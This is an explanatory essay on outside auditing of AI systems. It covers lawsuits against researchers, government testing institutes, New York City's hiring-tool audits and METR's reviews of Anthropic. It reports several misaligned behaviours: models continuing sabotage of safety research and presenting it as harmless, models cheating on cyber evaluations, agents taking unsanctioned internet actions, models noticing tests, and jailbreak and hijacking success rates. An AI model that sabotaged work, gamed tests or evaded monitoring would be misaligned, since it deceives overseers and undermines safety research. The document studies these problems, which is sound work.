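CCDH knew its research could lead to a lawsuit, because X had sued it in July 2023 over earlier reports about hate speech and misinformation. *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2024), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute. CCDH had accepted X's terms of service when it opened an account in 2019, and those terms prohibited scraping (automated data collection from a website) without permission. It then used a scraping tool to gather posts from ten accounts that X had reinstated. X also accused it of using another organisation's login to get data from Brandwatch, a social media analytics company.

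X said the reports had cost it at least tens of millions of dollars, largely in lost advertising. It accused CCDH of using flawed methods and choosing posts to suit its story. But X did not sue for defamation, so it did not have to prove that anything in the reports was false.

The court dismissed the case in March 2024, saying it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". It relied partly on a California law that lets judges quickly throw out weak lawsuits aimed at speech on public issues. X argued that the case concerned how CCDH had obtained data, not what it wrote. The court answered that gathering data for a report is newsgathering, which the law also protects. It added that X wanted compensation for damage to its reputation without having to make a defamation case.

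A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Elon Musk's Gifts to Web Scrapers*, described this ruling and one in X's case against the data seller Bright Data as two landmark victories for scrapers within 45 days. X appealed against the CCDH ruling, but the judges appeared sceptical at the hearing, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned X's claim for damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information.

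These rulings don't remove the risk for other auditors. A company might do better if it could show that the scraping itself had cost it money, and places outside California may not have a similar law. Even a successful defence is expensive. The appeal was still pending in January 2026, two and a half years after X filed the suit, and a group without CCDH's lawyers and supporters might have withdrawn its report long before then. X also sued Media Matters, another nonprofit, for reporting that major brands' advertisements had appeared next to neo-Nazi posts.

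### Safe harbours for testers

A company can also stop an outsider by closing her account, without going to court. This is a particular risk for people who test safeguards, because they have to make requests that the company forbids. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues, argues that the threat of a ban deters many researchers from doing this work at all, because they need the same accounts for other work. AI companies often say they support independent research, but don't state when testing would break their rules. According to the paper, OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, but researchers can't count on that.

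The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a promise by the company not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith and follow certain rules. Many software companies already make similar promises to people who report security flaws.

Someone caught using Grok to make sexualised pictures of a neighbour could claim to be testing its safeguards, and the neighbour is harmed either way. A company could ask testers to register in advance and use only photographs of people who have agreed to take part. But a company that decides who may register can choose its auditors, so it would be better for an outside body to decide. Companies also cannot exempt testers from criminal law. In many countries it is illegal to create sexual images of children, even to test whether a chatbot will do so. Counting existing posts at least doesn't create more of these images.

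Companies that resent scrutiny are also the least likely to make voluntary promises. X is very unlikely to offer one to CCDH while pursuing it in court, so protection for uninvited auditors probably has to come from outside the company. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses the protection of evaluators. To help with an audit like CCDH's, such protection would have to cover collecting public posts as well as testing models, because X's lawsuit was about scraping.

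## Government institutes in Britain and the United States as testers

Governments could protect auditors whom companies don't want, and they also test AI systems themselves. Britain does this through AISI, part of its science department, and the United States through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST. Companies have to get along with these governments, so they are less likely to sue or ban the institutes than to sue or ban a charity like CCDH. But both institutes rely on companies' voluntary cooperation to see a model before its release.

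Cheap evaluations have helped the institutes more with some models than with others. If a company publishes its model's weights (the numbers that training produces), a government can download the model and test it as it likes. The most capable models are closed, meaning their weights are not published. The institutes can now run many more tests on those too, but they still need the company's help.

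### Inspect

In April 2024 AISI released Inspect, its own free tool for testing models, which sends the prompts, records the answers and scores them. Testers can also use it to give a model tools, hold a conversation of several turns and have a judge model grade the result. To test for delusional sycophancy, a tester would supply the opening messages, instructions for the simulated user and a scoring rule, and Inspect would run the conversations and score them. AISI later added dozens of ready-made tests, a toolkit for running agents in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and Scout, which helps to analyse transcripts.

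CAISI also used Inspect for its agent tests of a Chinese model in 2026, and the current version of Petri uses it too. Anthropic lists Inspect and Scout among the tools that Petri joined at Meridian Labs.

Shared software makes it easier for one government to repeat another's test, but it can't show that a success was genuine. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so someone has to check how a model solved a task before counting it as solved.

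### Testing for sabotage

AI companies increasingly use their own models to help with safety research. A model that deliberately did this work badly could make later models less safe, and the damage might be hard to spot. AISI has built a test for such sabotage using Petri, a tool in which an auditor model makes up the environment that the target model works in.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an early round of testing that found no confirmed sabotage in four leading models. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues) describes the next round, in which the researchers tested four of Anthropic's Claude models. Two of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, were pre-release versions. The researchers ran the models inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to make the setting more realistic.

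The target plays a research agent at an AI company and carries out a whole task alone, such as adjusting how much autonomy a future model has. The 297 scenarios differ in the purpose and method of the research, and in whether it threatens the target's own continued operation. Judge models search the transcripts for sabotage, and people review what they find.

None of the four models sabotaged anything unprompted. When a behaviour is this rare, all of the judges' flags can be false alarms. The judges flagged some transcripts, but AISI checked these by hand and attributed the flags to judge error.

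Finding no sabotage in 297 scenarios does not rule out a low rate of it. If a model faced each scenario once and sabotaged 1% of such tasks, it would have about a 5% chance of completing all 297 without any sabotage. At that rate, a company that gave the model 10,000 research tasks could expect 100 acts of sabotage.

A second test starts with sabotage already under way. Another model writes a transcript in which an agent begins to undermine its task. The researchers cut the transcript short and give it to the target as its own earlier work. The target can report the problem and fix it, or continue the sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

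When the earlier transcript contained reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it presented its work as harmless 65% of the time, even though its private reasoning showed otherwise. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the figure was between 5% and 8%. AISI doesn't know why Mythos differs.

Opus 4.7 has the best result, but it is hard to interpret. Kirk and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 was notably prone to remark, unprompted, that it might be in a test. When asked, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use. Opus 4.7 may be better behaved, or it may have behaved well because it noticed the test. The 7% for Mythos is harder to dismiss, although few agents in real use will inherit somebody else's half-finished sabotage. AISI responds that companies run several models together, so one model could continue sabotage that another began.

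Anyone with a modest budget could build a similar test from Petri and run it on public models. AISI also had access to unreleased versions and a partnership with Anthropic, which money alone doesn't buy. The partnership also affects the evidence, since this round compares Anthropic's models only with each other.

### What a $168 test costs

AISI's work on hacking allows a rough comparison between the cost of running a test and the cost of obtaining one. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, about a new cyber range, a simulated computer network for practice attacks. AISI had planted a weak spot in earlier ranges for models to find, but it did not plant one in this range. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still got through it in all 12 runs, without human help.

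Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use. 12 runs at that price would cost about $2,000. But the range took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

AISI's staff costs for the range aren't public, but a hypothetical team of four, at $10,000 a month each, would cost $200,000 over five months. That is about a hundred times the cost of the 12 runs, so making the runs free would reduce the total by about 1%.

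The range may also soon become less useful. AISI had expected it to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it on its first use. It can still separate strong models by speed and cost, since the older GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. But passing no longer distinguishes between them, so AISI will have to pay for a harder range, and its five months of work will yield fewer useful tests.

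Despite five months of work with expert review, the set-up contained a mistake. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they began as an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence that the models can move through a well-protected network than that they can break into one. The next version will test the two separately. There were also no human defenders, so the test can't show whether a model would escape notice in a real company.

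OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of the model to test, with its cyber safeguards switched off. An outsider with her own copy of the range and $168 could have tested only the public version. If it refused to help, she would have learned something useful about the safeguards but very little about what the model can do without them. A regulator who wants to know what happens if the safeguards fail needs the version without them, and only OpenAI can provide it.

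A tester also needs a secure place to run such a model. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that during a cyber test in July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, without causing real-world harm. AISI has since tightened its security.

AISI's result agrees with OpenAI, which had already put the model in its own top category of cyber risk. That agreement is weak evidence of AISI's independence. AISI gave better evidence in September, when it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models. AISI depends on OpenAI and other companies for access, and OpenAI supplied GPT-6.2 Astra for testing less than two months after that report.

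### Chinese models with downloadable weights

CAISI does not need such cooperation to evaluate Chinese models. For its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, CAISI ran the downloaded weights on cloud computers it chose, so DeepSeek could not refuse the test, close CAISI's account or swap in a better-behaved version halfway through. CAISI could also use secret questions without revealing them to DeepSeek, whereas questions put to a closed model pass through the developer's servers.

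A tester that runs a model itself can introduce errors. To make sure that a poor score wasn't its own fault, CAISI first reproduced a result that DeepSeek had published for a science benchmark. A tester also can't learn anything from the weights about a company's internal records or the version it runs in its own app. And the tester gets the weights on the same day as everyone else, by which time it is too late to withdraw the model.

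CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. The results on six of the nine benchmarks explain the difference.

| Benchmark | Who has the tasks | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Anyone | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Anyone | 100% | 97% |
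| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Anyone | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | A few organisations | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | CAISI | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | CAISI, from a public collection | 71% | 32% |

(The 32% is an estimate from part of the benchmark.)

DeepSeek trails by 3 to 7 points on the three public benchmarks and by 33 to 39 points on the other three. One explanation is that DeepSeek's model was trained on public questions or similar ones. Another is that the public tests have become too easy to distinguish between good models, since no model can be far ahead of one that scores 97%. It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone which explanation is right, and both probably contribute.

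To combine the results, CAISI used a method from school testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times higher (3^2.3). If DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance.

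CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not drop the ones that DeepSeek did well on. But the results still depend on the choice of tests and their settings. On two of the agent benchmarks, CAISI allowed a weighted total of 1 million tokens per task, far below the budgets at which AISI saw the newest models improve. CAISI also notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in settings.

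Secret tests have a drawback too, because outsiders can't repeat them. A sceptic can download DeepSeek V4 and rerun the mathematics questions, but has to trust CAISI's results on PortBench, a secret test that contributes a good deal to the eight-month figure.

### A tester with interests

How far to trust CAISI's evaluations depends partly on its purpose. Its mission statement includes representing American interests abroad and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Readers would be somewhat suspicious if an AI company published such a comparison of itself with a competitor, and they should treat a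 government's comparison the same way.

The 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Its most serious findings were about security. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, the same model answered 94% of openly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These findings are relevant to a bank choosing a model for customer service, whatever Lutnick's motives.

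A government institute's interests are more likely to affect which questions it asks than to make it report false numbers. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. In December 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. These results are useful, but the test covers only one government's propaganda, so a model that repeated another government's would pass.

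There is some evidence against a simple bias. The 2025 announcement said that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but the 2026 evaluation found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI listed this among its main findings. CAISI also reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in languages other than Chinese.

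Other testers can check the rest because the weights are public. AISI found that two recent Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. That lag is slightly shorter than the eight months CAISI found, but it covers only hacking. The two institutes then jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found it behind the leading closed American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Because Britain is a close ally of the United States, confirmation from a country with no stake in the race would be more convincing, and any such country with enough computers could provide it.

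### NIST's draft guidance

CAISI also writes guidance for other testers. In January 2026 NIST published the first public draft of AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmark evaluations that CAISI wrote from its experience of testing leading models. It covers how to decide what to measure and choose benchmarks, how to run them, and how to analyse and report the results. It is mainly for technical staff at AI companies, at their customers and at outside evaluators, but it is also meant to help buyers of AI systems understand test reports.

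NIST took comments until 31 March and seems not to have issued a later version by early December. Other testers already rely on the draft. NAAIMES (2026), the International Network's guide to automated evaluation, doesn't cover the special problems of testing agents and refers readers to AI 800-2, among other works. The draft may also need the most work on agents. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports its researchers' findings on how reliably agents repeat a success, which a single benchmark score doesn't show.

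A guide like AI 800-2 can help careful newcomers avoid mistakes, and it gives buyers questions to ask. It does less to prevent careless auditing, because nobody checks whether testers who cite the guide have followed it.

NIST has begun a testing programme of its own, in which developers do not see the test data beforehand. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will start with models that interpret both images and text.

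### Thirty days before release

The US government's access to closed American models now depends on an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order encourages companies to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before public release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days, and that the administration withdrew a stricter version after the industry complained. The order forbids agencies to require a licence or any other permission before release. It also sets up a classified benchmarking process, whose results the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

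Thirty days is plenty of time to run tests that already exist. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on 17 November. But neither 30 nor 90 days would be enough to build another test like Zero Energy. The main drawback of the shorter period is that the government has less time to investigate a surprise, for example to find out whether a model that behaved perfectly had noticed the test. An institute that keeps a stock of validated tests can do much more in a month than one that starts building them when the model arrives.

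By September the administration had not published the framework that contains the details of the arrangement. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to release it. The signatories ranged from the libertarian-leaning Americans for Prosperity to the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats. They argued that early access could give the government power to block or restrict public access to a model, and that people should know the rules for using that power. They also feared that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and said that Congress needed to see it before writing laws.

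The order's ban on licensing answers part of the first objection, because the order gives the government no formal power to stop a release. The government may still have informal power over a company that wants federal contracts, which is hard to judge while the framework is unpublished. Some secrecy is justified, because companies could train their models on published test questions and a detailed hacking test could help attackers. The signatories accept that the government may have to withhold parts of the framework.

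These reasons apply to the test questions but hardly at all to the procedure. The government could publish who decides, what standards apply, how long a review takes and what happens after a bad result, while keeping every question secret. CAISI did something similar with DeepSeek V4. It named its private benchmark, described what it measures and published the scores without releasing the tasks.

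## New York City's hiring-tool law: audits required and bought

A government can also make companies pay others to do the testing. New York City was the first to do this for commercial AI systems. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain software to decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023.

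The test the law requires was cheap from the start, since it takes only a spreadsheet and a few dozen divisions. If the cost of testing were the main obstacle to auditing, New York should have plenty of good audits.

### What employers must do

The law covers software that scores, ranks or sorts applicants, such as a program that reads résumés and picks people to interview. An employer that uses such a tool for a job in the city must get a bias audit every year and publish a summary on its website. It must also tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

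The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the summary to give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and how each group fared. Auditors aren't independent if they helped make, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor (the company that sells the tool), or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still pay them for the audit, and nobody else is likely to.

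The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. It also doesn't require employers to act on a bad result. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), this law lets an employer keep using a tool that favours one group, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### The impact ratio

The core of the audit is the impact ratio, which is the percentage of a group's applicants that the tool selects, divided by the same percentage for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, and white applicants are the most-selected group, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6.

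US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

The city's rules include a worked example of a tool that screens résumés. Three of its seven racial and ethnic groups are shown here.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
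| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

The auditor repeats this for both sexes and for 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. That makes 23 selection rates and 23 ratios, or 46 divisions.

The ratio is unstable for small groups. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the auditor gives a reason and still publishes the group's size and selection rate. These 17 women make up 0.7% of the data, and theirs is the only ratio in the example below the federal threshold of 0.8. An auditor could therefore omit it and report no ratio below the threshold.

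The ratio doesn't show whether the tool picks people who are good at the job. A tool that chose at random would score close to 1 for every large group and be useless to the employer. The law also doesn't require audits to cover age or disability, so a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could have perfect ratios.

Many tools give applicants a score and let the employer decide how high a score is enough. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 scorers, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.05 / 0.15, or 0.33. The audit would not report this second ratio.

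### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

The best-known study of compliance is *Null Compliance*, by Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024). In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers and searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, for up to half an hour per employer. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had collected 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

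The study can't show how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit broke the law. An employer may have published nothing because it uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or is still looking for an auditor. It may also have got an audit and hidden it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether there should be one. Their sample also over-represented employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

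Employers have a lot of room to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and two other factors 30% each needs an audit. It could use the same software without an audit if it weighted all three equally and never let the score overrule the rest. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

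Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Some of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

A later study found more bad results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for every audit published up to November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

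The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. If 2.3% of ratios are below 0.8, as in the Cornell study, and each audit contains 20 independent ratios, about 38% of audits will have at least one low ratio. So employers do publish some unfavourable numbers, but nobody knows how many they withhold.

### Problems with the data

In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. In several audits, it was missing for more than half of applicants. The city's example leaves out 250 people for this reason. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the ratio for Black applicants would be 0.51 instead of 0.84. If the tool selected them all, Black applicants would have the highest selection rate, and the ratio for white applicants would fall to 0.79.

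Those are extreme cases, but Gerchick and colleagues made a similar calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Even if the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, 28% could be below 0.8, which leaves many of the favourable results in doubt.

Some audits used no data from real applicants. The rules allow invented "test data" when an employer has too little data of its own, and they set no standard for the test data. Gerchick and colleagues found an audit that had used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, so its ratios gave no information about the hiring tool.

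Employers may also pool their data with others who use the same tool. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to share some results. Pooling gives the auditor larger groups, but someone applying to JetBlue can't tell how much of the audit is based on JetBlue's own data.

*Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, helps explain the causes of these problems through interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, conducted between July and December 2023. Several described trouble getting data, because the law makes the employer responsible for the audit but the vendor often holds the records. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get them. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city forbids. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were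 women.

An auditor could please a client by analyzing only favorable records. One interviewee said of a client's records that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewee had not done so, but a reader of the published summary couldn't tell whether the rows had been picked that way.

The auditors also disagreed about whether they should only assess clients or also sell them advice on how to improve. Many audited existing clients, and some early audits came from another department of the employer's own company. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The formula also caused confusion. An impact ratio cannot be above 1 by definition, yet 54% of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' collection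 had at least one that was.

### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective.

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's hotline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of these calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer in question. (They write for DCI Consulting, one of the two most frequent auditors in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.)

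The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way employers had posted the results. Nobody has established how many of the 17 were actual violations. The department had chosen the 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits, so its review couldn't catch employers that hadn't published one.

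The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. The lack of evidence means little, because applicants often don't know that software has scored them, and most of the test complaints were misrouted. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to fix the complaints system, get technical help and check that employers renew their audits each year. But it refused to look for violations without a complaint or to find out why complaints were so rare.

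Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that the department can.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and it has a new division for research and data analysis. WilmerHale, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, advises clients to list the automated hiring tools they use. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the city is working on a wider strategy.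 More staff will make the most difference if the department now looks for employers who have published nothing.

### What the law achieved

An interviewee told Groves and colleagues that the law was like a first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others. The comparison has some merit, because the law made employers publish selection rates by race and sex, calculated with a common formula. Without the published tables, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't have found the random scores or worked out how much the missing data mattered.

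The law also created a market for audits, in which Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 firms. Some of the auditors interviewed were already borrowing standards from other kinds of assurance work or drafting their own. Several said the law got clients interested in how they use AI more generally. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York. That may or may not have made its hiring fairer, since human recruiters can also be biased and the law doesn't require employers to publish impact ratios for their decisions.

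But the market is small and may not last. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. They found 2024 successors for 13 of their 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, in which case they didn't need a new audit.

### What cheaper tests could fix

Making the calculation even cheaper would change almost nothing. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their auditing company, Eticas, built to automate the law's tests. The difficulties they report include working out what data an audit needs and whether that data is reliable.

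When data on applicants' race and sex are missing, an auditor could have a language model write thousands of pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, and check whether the hiring tool scores both the same. She would know the race and sex each name was meant to suggest. But this only tests whether the name affects the score. A tool that marks down career breaks would pass this test but might still reject more women than men among real applicants. The auditor would also need access to the tool, which vendors don't give readily.

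Automation could help most with finding and checking published audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours on this work. An agent could search the websites of all 391 employers in the Cornell study for about $720, if each search cost $1.84, the average price of an agent's run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It could also flag audits that are out of date, omit required figures or contain ratios above 1. The city could do this every month. The search would not show why an employer had published nothing, but it would give the department a list of employers to ask.

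Cheap tests do not raise the quality of auditors and may lower it. A careful auditor who chases the vendor for missing records publishes the same kind of summary as one who takes whatever spreadsheet the client sends, so careful auditors may be driven out of the market, as good used cars are when buyers can't tell them from lemons. Changing who chooses and pays the auditor might help more, and researchers have tested this in other industries.

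Employers can also decide that the law doesn't cover their tools, and the price of a test doesn't affect that decision. Wright and colleagues suggest closing this gap by defining the tools according to what they do. Any software that scores or ranks applicants would then need an audit, regardless of how the employer uses the score.

An employer with a bad result also has a reason not to publish it, because a published ratio of 0.7 could help someone sue for discrimination. If an audit costs $10,000 and publishing the result adds a 5% chance of losing a $1 million lawsuit, obeying the law costs the employer $60,000 on average. A year-long violation can bring up to $547,500 in fines, but with a 1% chance of getting caught, not publishing costs only about $5,500 on average. A free audit would reduce the cost of obeying to $50,000, which is still far more than the cost of not publishing. If the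 chance of getting caught rose to 20%, not publishing would cost about $110,000, and the employer would save money by publishing even if the audit still cost $10,000.

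## METR's reviews of Anthropic: what confidential access adds

Auditors of New York's hiring tools often struggled to get records from the companies that held them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI, got much more information from Anthropic. In autumn 2026, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's latest risk report, and its own assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. All three used information that Anthropic keeps confidential.

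An outsider can use Bloom or Petri to learn how a released Claude model behaves in conversation, but not what Anthropic's unreleased models can do, whether Anthropic would notice one of them misbehaving on company computers, or how fast the next one is improving.

### The claim that misalignment risk was low

Anthropic published the risk report on 14 August 2026. It covers the models the company had on 15 July, including "Model 2", which it uses internally and doesn't plan to release. One section is about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings was "low". In February it had said "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

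Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests this conclusion on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic also claims that its safeguards, such as monitoring, would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave, but it thinks they are only "somewhat likely" to contain misalignment that is both hidden and pervasive.

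These claims can partly substitute for each other. If a model can't cause a catastrophe, it matters less whether it would try to or whether anyone is monitoring it.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section's argument on METR's behalf. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". They had none of the wider access that Anthropic has since given METR.

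The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

The internal version also made Jurkovic and colleagues think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because it included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Suppose a reader of the public version thinks that monitoring would stop nine in ten dangerous acts, but the withheld examples suggest five in ten. The share that gets through is then 50% instead of 10%, so the expected harm from the same model is five times higher. No test of the public chatbot could have shown this weakness,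 because the monitoring covers how Anthropic's own staff and systems use the models.

Weak monitoring also helps explain why METR's agreement with Anthropic depends so much on the model's limited ability, which has to be established again for every more capable model.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's November assessment was about how soon such models might arrive. If AI does more of the research that produces the next AI, progress could move too fast for the people responsible for making it safe to keep up. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

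In the public risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said a true figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. Someone who read only the public version would have thought the company was further from its threshold than its own staff did.

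METR wanted to make its own estimate, so between 12 August and 29 October Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, forecasts for a future model and about 15 interviews with staff. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements. Britain's AISI, by contrast, runs its own tests on models before their release.

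The main published evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one number. METR compared the score's growth before and after October 2025 and found that it rose about 1.9 times as fast afterwards.

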